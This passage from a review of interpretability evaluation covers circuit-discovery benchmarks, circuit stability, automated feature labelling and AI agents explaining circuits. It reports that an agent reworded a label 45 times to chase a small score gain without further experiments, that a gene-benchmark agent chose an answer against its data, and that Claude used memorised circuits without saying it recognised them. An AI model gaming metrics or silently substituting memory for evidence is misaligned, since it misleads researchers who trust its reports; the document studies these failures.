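The main text says all four circuits from trained models were found by hand, but an appendix credits the induction circuit to Conmy and colleagues, who developed the search method ACDC. If the appendix is right, the only one of the four found by search did best. The paper is also inconsistent about the Python circuit, which passes the minimality test in the main results but fails it in the appendix, where fewer than half of its connections can be distinguished from the idle ones.

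This is weak evidence that circuits found by search hold up better. The induction circuit comes from a two-layer model with no MLP layers, where there is much less to miss than in GPT-2 small, and Shi and colleagues tested it by replacing activity with zeros instead of activity from other prompts. A circuit passes the localisation test if the test finds no relationship, and they did not check how often the test misses a real one. The induction circuit was also the furthest from passing the preservation test, outscoring its model on only 3% of examples, compared with 24% for the IOI circuit.

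The hand-made circuits did much better against a more forgiving standard. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so the researchers had clearly found something real. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness, so both circuits also included unnecessary parts. This fits ACDC's result on Greater-Than, where the search kept only about a quarter of the hand-made circuit's connections.

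### Networks with a known answer

Testing against a known circuit avoids the question of whose circuit to treat as correct. Compiled transformers have known circuits, but their weights look nothing like those of a trained network. *InterpBench* (2024) produces models with fairly natural weights and circuits in known places. As Khan and colleagues describe it, *InterpBench* starts with a compiled transformer, then trains a new model so that swapping activity inside it has the same effect as the matching swap in the original. Training also penalises any contribution from components outside the circuit.

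On this collection of 86 networks, ACDC was much better at finding the true circuit than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a model to switch off. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts. The networks are very small, and nearly all do one simple job, whereas a language model does thousands at once. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large model, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will.

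*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with more realistic models. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The main score is the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. Averaging across sizes stops a method from doing well merely because someone picked a convenient threshold. The benchmark also includes one IOI model with a known circuit, scored by AUC.

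| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (distance, lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance) | Harder science questions, Llama 3.1 8B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow to run |
| Single gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending the prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
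| EAP-IG, blending internal activity | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Too much memory |
| EAP-IG on whole components | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average, though several methods came close and the ranking changes from column to column. On GPT-2 small, the most studied model, nearly all the methods that score connections do equally well. Their results differ only on newer models and harder tasks. Methods that select whole heads and layers do badly, partly because selecting a head or layer also includes all its outgoing connections.

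The poor results from patching every connection are more surprising, because the gradient methods only estimate what patching measures directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because patching is so slow. They also note that it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are patched together.

Circuits did best in the contest when the search and the test replaced activity in the same way, as Mueller and colleagues expected, so high scores partly reflect that match.

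A public competition used the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the most effective entries combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable. Wu and colleagues' 2026 method, CEAP, refines how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Its circuits are about as faithful as EAP-IG's and at least as stable when the prompts change.

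Mueller and colleagues scored only algorithms as baselines. A hand-made circuit would be awkward to enter because it has a single size, and their benchmark requires circuits of ten different sizes.

### How many explanations fit one network

Even when a circuit gets a good faithfulness score, a very different circuit might score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their simplest example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), so it outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1. An algorithm could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. It could also check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

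A made-up network with two neurons, u and v, shows how several explanations can fit. Its output is 3u − 2v, and any positive output counts as a yes.

| Inputs | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

To describe these neurons in words, someone has to decide how much activity counts as "on". If u counts as on at 1 or above and v only at 3, then u means "at least one", v means "both", and the network computes "u but not v". If u counts as on only at 2 and v at 1 or above, the meanings swap and the network computes "v but not u". Both descriptions give the right answer for every input.

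An intervention can show which description is wrong. If we run the network on 0 and 1 but copy in u's activity from the run on 1 and 1, u is 2, v is 1 and the output is 4, which means yes. This fits the description in which u means "at least one", because u was already on and the answer should stay yes. If u meant "both", the copied activity would have switched it on and the answer should have become no, so that description is wrong.

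Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork of the trained network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be described as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways, which makes about 45,500 explanations. They then worked as a researcher with a hypothesis would, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention, the kind of swap just described. Both algorithms passed, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

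The larger number probably overstates the problem, because some of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two, and the gate descriptions only had to match the network's ordinary activity. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they held up under interventions.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2% did when they started from algorithms.

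Nobody can run such a count on a language model, so it is unclear how far the result carries over. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model learns far more than four tasks. But in a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

More data would not necessarily help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which better statistical practice can reduce, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In circuit work, it attributes non-identifiability mainly to networks having several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit. The paper recommends more targeted interventions, which can distinguish explanations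 that have made the same predictions in every test so far.

### Whether a hypothesis removes the ambiguity

Starting from an algorithm produced far fewer explanations, partly because it tested fewer candidates. The reduction is therefore weaker evidence for human hypotheses than it seems. Méloux and colleagues count 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this kind could implement, and in their simplest example they tested only two. A researcher who had thought of only one of the two would have found it in the network, seen it pass every intervention and had no reason to look for the other, which also fit.

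Search, like manual work, hides alternative circuits by returning only one, but the alternatives are easier to expose because anyone can run the algorithm again with different settings. A search result lists connections without making a prediction, so two results differ only in which connections they include. An explicit hypothesis does make predictions, and it is most useful when there is a rival to test it against. If the two predict different results for some input or intervention, researchers can run that experiment, as Zhong and colleagues did with the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition.

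How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it only needs to predict or control behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Rival accounts of a network, however, may make the same predictions for the prompts researchers tried and different ones for new prompts, so someone who wants to know whether a model will behave safely in an unfamiliar situation needs to know which account is right.

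### Circuits that change with the prompts

Researchers can repeat a search on fresh prompts and check whether it finds the same circuit. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits each have 100 connections and share 72 of them, the index is 72/128, or 0.56.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found about that average in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* when they redrew the prompts at random from the same collection and repeated the search 100 times. They used EAP-IG on three standard tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama circuits varied more. Newly generated prompts and paraphrases gave averages of 0.79 and 0.80. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if it averages above 0.8 when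 they redraw the prompts.

Changing the settings of the search could alter the circuit more than changing the data did. In one Llama model, some settings produced circuits whose index with the most typical circuit for the same task was below 0.1. This low overlap means little on IOI, where all the circuits were poor, with only 3 to 12 connections and a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. But it also occurred on Greater-Than, where those circuits gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. Circuits that work about equally well can therefore share very few connections.

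Part of the instability comes from the model, so a better algorithm won't remove it. Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, by patching, and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. People who analyse circuits by hand rely on the same kind of patching, so their measurements must vary as well.

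Wu and colleagues trace much of the remaining variation to wording. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits had a lot in common within a group but almost nothing across groups. IOI and Greater-Than also showed differences between templates. These differences are hard to reconcile with the 0.80 for paraphrases, although that figure excludes subject-verb agreement, and averaging over many prompts may hide differences between individual ones.

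If Wu and colleagues are right, there may be no single circuit for a task as people define it. A circuit they found on one prompt should have made the model favour plural verbs, but when they applied it to another prompt, it made the model favour singular verbs. Training models to use very few connections didn't solve the problem, because circuits for entirely different tasks overlapped more, as well as circuits for different templates. The warning applies equally to circuits found by hand. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score depends on which of the two names comes first.

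*CircuitSteer* (2026) is more encouraging. It uses circuits of sparse autoencoder features to reduce toxic or sycophantic output from Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers redrew the examples, the connections overlapped by only 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, yet the changes to the model's activity were nearly identical and worked about equally well. The method averages over all the features in a circuit, so individual connections make little difference. The researchers compared only two draws, but the result suggests that an unstable circuit can still be useful.

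*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability in image models. It ran its search 40 times for each of 100 kinds of object, and the circuits for the same kind overlapped by 0.97 on average. Each run combined the results of 1,000 random deletions, which smooths out much of the chance variation. The runs differed in their random seeds, so the result is weaker evidence of what would happen with new images.

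### The missing head-to-head comparison

Search probably finds circuits with fewer unnecessary connections than people do. Shi and colleagues found many spare connections in two well-known hand-made circuits, and ACDC had already left out most of one of those circuits. But search algorithms are designed to keep a score high with few connections, so this result is largely expected, and it doesn't establish that the smaller circuit is closer to the model's real mechanism. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller IOI circuit that was more faithful than their full one, even though it left out the backup heads.

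None of these studies runs the full set of tests on both a hand-made circuit and one found by search for the same behaviour. Shi and colleagues come closest, but their one search result and three hand-made circuits perform different tasks, mostly in different models. MIB scores only algorithms. A fairer test would give people some of InterpBench's networks, without showing them the known circuits, and score the circuits they found on the same scale as ACDC's.

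Nobody has measured how stable manual analysis is, either. All the figures for redrawn prompts come from algorithms, because repeating a search takes minutes or hours, while repeating a study like Wang and colleagues' could take months. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which different groups of neuroscientists analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results. Interpretability researchers could run a similar test on IOI by giving several teams different sentence templates and no access to the published circuit, though it would now be hard to find a team that hadn't already read about it.

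## Whether machine-written descriptions of features hold up

Researchers have compared people and machines more directly on labelling features than on finding circuits. The results depend heavily on how the researchers scored the labels.

A good label predicts which text activates a feature, which text leaves it inactive, and how the model's output changes when researchers change the feature. Most scores test only part of this. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" and nothing else, but a language model labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use this example to show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. OpenAI's original test used five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", as the label predicts. If one passage in 1,000 mentions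 "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the label makes no mistakes in 99.5% of tests. It does much worse on passages that someone writes to fit the label.

| Test passages | With "2000" | With "2001" | With neither | Label's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest and five random | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Ten written to fit the label | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 of 10 |

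The label covers everything that activates the neuron, but it is too broad, so it fails to predict when the neuron stays silent.

### The first check of GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6%, which were those that scored at least 0.8. For each label, they used GPT-3.5 to write 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. They also collected text that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether that text fitted the label.

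On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fitted its label, and only 50% of the text that activated it fitted the label. One neuron was labeled "days of the week", but it did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence and did activate in another about Philadelphia. Labels with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on this test, but all 300 scores fell between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any relationship harder to detect.

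Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with "2024". If certain neurons carry the year, copying in their activity from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". They ran swaps like this for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than random ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect.

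This is a harsh test of a single label, because the model spreads these concepts over hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer, so even a correct label might have failed the test. But anyone using the labels to choose which neurons to edit would have done about as well choosing at random.

GPT-4's labels were also often vague. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to", and a label such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

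Researchers have since improved the units they label, the labellers and the tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported higher scores for sparse autoencoder features than for the alternatives tested. Scores fell considerably when the test used only random passages, but the features stayed ahead. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose design allows only a few neurons to be active at once. GPT-4o mini's labels for its neurons predicted activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 67% for an ordinary model of the same width and 50% for guessing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to write labels, using the features' measured activity as feedback, and tests the labels against both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. Goodfire's neuron study went further by replacing neurons' activity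 with values predicted from their descriptions. None of these studies repeats Huang and colleagues' tests on the same neurons, so it is hard to say how much labels have improved.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Even a correct label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the open Pythia models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

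- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before training, when its weights were still random;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then used the labels to take the fuzzing test. The three random versions scored close to the ordinary model, and only the control was far behind, which suggests that the score doesn't depend much on what a model has learned. The detection test gave similar results.

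The control helps explain why. A random network still receives the same list of numbers every time a given token appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that token. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "papers" and was correctly labeled as such. In the control, the numbers for a word change each time it appears, so there is nothing consistent to label.

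Heap and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose the activity x is a sum of a few feature directions, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same strengths. Random weights can therefore pass on structure that was already in the text. A real network also has non-linear steps, but in small simulations these kept much of the structure and sometimes seemed to sharpen it.

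The researchers did find a difference that was not reflected in the scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. A feature that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on eight has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, which suggests that the random models' features mostly detected single tokens. The trained models also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their labels.

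Many labels for the random networks were therefore accurate. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average labelling score cannot show that autoencoders learn something useful from trained models, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful.

### Replies and harder tests

In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter reported that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the labelling pipeline partly explained it. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on the one-billion-parameter Pythia, using detection instead of fuzzing. The trained model scored only slightly higher, so the choice of test is at most part of the explanation. The trained model did much better on sparse probing, which measures whether a few features are enough to recognise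 a concept such as a passage's language. The random model scored better on another of the benchmark's measures, although these measures were designed to compare autoencoders on the same model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and instead randomised part of the autoencoder by requiring each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. Labels for these features scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

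Calling the directions "close" to their starting points is generous, because each could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. That leaves room for a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The encoder could also learn freely, and it determines when each feature is active, which is what these labels describe. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the labelling score does fall when activity patterns are close to random.

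In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. Each accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. If the same happens in language models, researchers could accurately label features that the model doesn't use. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

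Harder tests seem to distinguish real structure from random structure better. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses a language model to predict the results of clinical trials and compares three ways of dividing up the model's activity.

| Labelled unit | Pass a standard test | Pass a harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 46% | 25% |
| Single numbers in the model's activity | 25% | 7% |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% |

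Autoencoder features passed the standard test about twice as often as random directions, and the harder test about six times as often. Retraining the autoencoder is another useful check. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high detection scores for a random version of GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different starting point.

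*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running every method on a randomised copy of the network as well as on the trained one. The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. To see where a finding comes from, researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a copy of the network saved partway through training.

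Some researchers now apply such controls to their own results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect changes that fine-tuning made to a model. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's features with random directions, they detected the changes just as clearly, so they did not call the result a signature of autoencoder features.

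### One-pass labels, an agent and human experts

Random controls test the features and the score, but they don't show whether people would write better labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne studied this on a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. They started with labels from Delphi, a widely used one-pass labelling library from the research group EleutherAI, and judged 19 of the first 50 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates a feature, although the feature's effect on the next token would have explained it better. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". The other three were hard to read, including one that used 89 words for a pattern the researchers could describe in 14.

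They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write passages to test a hypothesis, and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. When one feature seemed to respond to the word "video", the agent wrote sentences about music videos. These did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to recorded evidence. Human experts labelled features with similar tools on Neuronpedia, a website for examining features. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the automatic labels and did the scoring. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared all three sets of labels on 27 features.

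| Who or what wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The experts did barely better than guessing on detection and fuzzing, but their labels were probably not that poor. One feature is active in the phrase "so far". Delphi's label named that phrase and scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The scorer probably misapplied the longer label. Both labels make the same prediction for a passage that contains "so far", and few random passages contain the other phrases, so the additions should have lowered the score very little.

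Another expert wrote that a feature anticipates a word related to applications. This label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the text that activates the feature scored 85.5%. Even a true statement about what the model will write next is hard to use for picking out passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of features are of this type, and all the automatic methods mislabelled them.

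The experts also tried to account for weak activations, which make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier than the strongest ones. Their labels therefore contained more qualifications. Phrasing alone probably doesn't explain the low detection scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that paraphrasing a label usually had little effect on detection, although it did affect fuzzing.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling, because many features are too messy for any short label to describe. Scores do fall for features whose activity is spread over many tokens. Even the best label averaged only 77% for the most spread-out group, compared with 92% for the most concentrated. But a ceiling would not explain why the experts scored so far below the other two.

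The agent's behaviour is better evidence that the score favours one style. As the researchers refined its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because those scored well. It rarely amplified features, since knowing their effect on the output did not raise its score. In one run, it reworded a label 45 times, trying for a 2% gain, without doing any more experiments. Both Delphi and the agent did worse than a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label.

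This does not establish that the experts' labels were better. The experts wrote them to meet criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne had chosen, and the study included no blind comparison by other readers. To settle the "so far" case, someone could write passages containing "thus far" and "to date" and see which label predicts the feature's activity. The study does show that an agent costing $0.39 to $1.70 per feature did not improve on one-pass labels by the usual measures, at least with a small model.

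Scores for individual features also need more caution than averages. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same features on several random samples of passages. The averages hardly changed, but the ten highest-scoring features often differed between samples. With detection, the overlap was about what chance would produce. A researcher who selects features for a safety test by their labelling scores could therefore end up with a largely arbitrary set.

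### Grouping features in attribution graphs

To explain a particular answer, researchers have to combine many labels by grouping related features in an attribution graph. Doing this by hand can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, GPT-5 mini does it in three steps. It forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features, and then merges similar groups and drops irrelevant ones. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one.

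The researchers compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs from Gemma 2 2B. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick either the group's feature from ten feature labels or the five passages out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Groups made by | Picked the right feature | Picked the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
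| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random choice | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature test favours GPT-5 mini because the model formed its groups by reading the same kind of labels that the test uses. The two did about equally well on the passage test, which is fairer.

In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the pipeline found a group of features for the intermediate step. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", for example, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In two of the three failures, GPT-5 mini missed relevant features in the graph, and in the third the graph contained none. GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt and the model's most likely answers, so it could have guessed "Texas" without much help from the features. But the groups did contain features that affected the answer, since suppressing the features in these groups made the right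 answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely.

A search for unexpected behaviour produced much less. The conference abstract of *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports 200 graphs made from Wikipedia text, and the full paper reports 1,000. GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each annotated graph was, and the researchers read the top ten and found two worth presenting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when allowed to continue, the model wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers take this as a sign of planning. It could also be an ordinary association between rivers and the word "Fork", and they report no intervention that would distinguish the two.

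The pipeline worked less well on raw neurons, which Goodfire's researchers consider a good basis for interpretability. On the same 100 questions about capitals, it placed 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. This may be partly because the researchers kept about three times as many neurons as features per graph.

The pipeline had a more basic weakness on arithmetic. The researchers ran it on about 200 addition problems, which language models solve with parallel paths, and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting groups. Only 12 names described any step of a calculation. Most referred to a digit or symbol in the problem, and most of the rest indicated only that a number was about to appear. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the passage test. The name "digit 4" is easy to match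 to the group's features, but it does not help explain how the model adds 114 and 405.

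## Whether AI agents can propose and test explanations as well as researchers do

Explaining a circuit is harder than labelling a feature, because a component's function often depends on what other components do. An attention head that influences another head may barely affect the output by itself. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations of circuits with researchers' published explanations. In June, Khan and colleagues tested agents on circuits whose correct explanations follow from a known program.

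### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues chose six circuits that already had published explanations. Two perform indirect object identification (IOI), one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, and a third performs the Greater-Than task. The other three are for completing an acronym, recalling the colour of an object, and recalling which object is in a particular box. Haklay and three of these colleagues had helped write the published explanation of the box circuit.

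The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and studied one component at a time. It could look at a head's attention, patch its activity, or use the logit lens, which treats a component's output as if it were the model's final output and shows which tokens it promotes. Afterwards, Claude used the agent's descriptions to group components with the same function, without running more experiments. The one-pass version worked from the same tools' results on ten prompts.

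GPT-5 judged each description by choosing the published description that matched it best. The researchers also measured how closely the system's groups agreed with the published groups. Over three runs of each task, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component. The agent and the version that made a single pass over fixed results both came fairly close to the experts, but neither matched them consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the single-pass version.

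A high score can be easy to get on some of these tasks. In the box task, 40 of the 64 heads belong to a group that supposedly fetches the right object, so a system that gave every head this description would be right 62.5% of the time.

The tools may also have limited the agent. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit. The agent's patching tool reported only changes in the model's next-token probabilities, so it could not isolate the effect of one head on another, no matter how many rounds of experiments the agent ran.

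Comparing final answers also gives an agent no credit for good experiments. In one run, the agent studied a Name Mover, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output. It proposed five explanations and tested them with different verbs, a different order of names and sentences about three people. It concluded that the head picks out human recipients and does not respond to companies, which is more specific than the published description.

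The agent also concluded that the head carries information about position but not about which name it has found. This seems to conflict with the agent's own results, in which the head strongly promoted the name it attended to, and with Wang and colleagues' evidence that these heads copy names. A judge that only has to choose the closest of six published descriptions could miss both the useful detail and the mistake.

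### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the published descriptions are doubtful. The agent disagreed with the label of the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, so the researchers checked that head and found that it usually attends most to a token other than the previous one.

The researchers found a larger problem in the box task. They checked the 40 heads that supposedly fetch the right object on 500 prompts, and only 12 attended most to that object in more than half of the prompts. One head attended most to it in just 2%. When the researchers applied the logit lens to another head, its top prediction was one of the wrong objects in 66% of cases. The heads may still retrieve the object collectively, but an agent that accurately described some of them individually would have lost marks.

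### Answers the model already knew

A language model may also have memorized the published answer before it runs any experiments. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without web access. For five of the six groups in their test, Claude correctly listed all 16 heads by layer and number. Its only two mistakes were extra heads in the Duplicate Token group. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

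This was easy to miss during the main test because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions did not use the published names for the heads. It also did not reproduce the published answers perfectly, although it could recite most of them when asked.

Claude could also make good guesses about circuits it did not remember. It said it did not recognise the box circuit, but suggested that the model being studied would link each object to its box, store the link, find the box named in the question and retrieve the object. This broadly matched the published account. Researchers have explained only a few circuits in detail, mostly for simple tasks, so an AI agent can often guess what the parts do.

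To find out whether the systems used the experimental results at all, the researchers gradually replaced them with noise:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the system sees the real result, and at α = 1 it sees only a shuffled version. Suppose a head gives one name 0.85 of its attention and three other tokens 0.05 each, and the shuffle moves the large weight to one of the other tokens. At α = 0.6, the real name gets

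0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.37

and the other token gets

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53.

The wrong token now looks more important on this prompt. But if the shuffle produces a different wrong token each time, the real name will still stand out over many prompts.

On the IOI task, both systems did much worse once α rose above 0.7, so they weren't relying on memory alone. Below that level, their scores hardly changed. They may have found the real pattern despite the noise, or they may have filled the gaps from memory, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

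Reversing the evidence is a stricter test than blurring it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applied this test to questions about gene activity in cells. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then edited the data to remove the evidence for the right answer or make it point to a different one. Only 41% of runs gave the right answer on the original data, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one case, an agent noticed that a gene was missing from the data but still chose it, and the benchmark marked the answer correct.

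Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but they often trusted what they already believed about a familiar gene. A similar test for circuits would swap the experimental results of a Name Mover and an S-Inhibition Head and check whether the agent's descriptions swapped too.

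### Swapping heads instead of checking an answer key

Haklay and colleagues also developed a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it writes to the running sum. The researchers exchanged each set separately and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved:

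distance between two heads = ½ × (√JSD after swapping attention weights + √JSD after swapping output weights)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this for each head:

score = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance from the others in its group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table shows the average score over all heads and, for the two automated systems, over repeated runs as well.

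| Task | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Objects in boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, and the experts' groups scored at least as high as either system's average. The agent scored higher than the one-pass system on the two IOI tasks and slightly lower on the other three, but most of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The best runs sometimes matched or beat the experts, as with a score of 0.30 on acronyms, but picking the best of many runs overstates how well a system usually performs.

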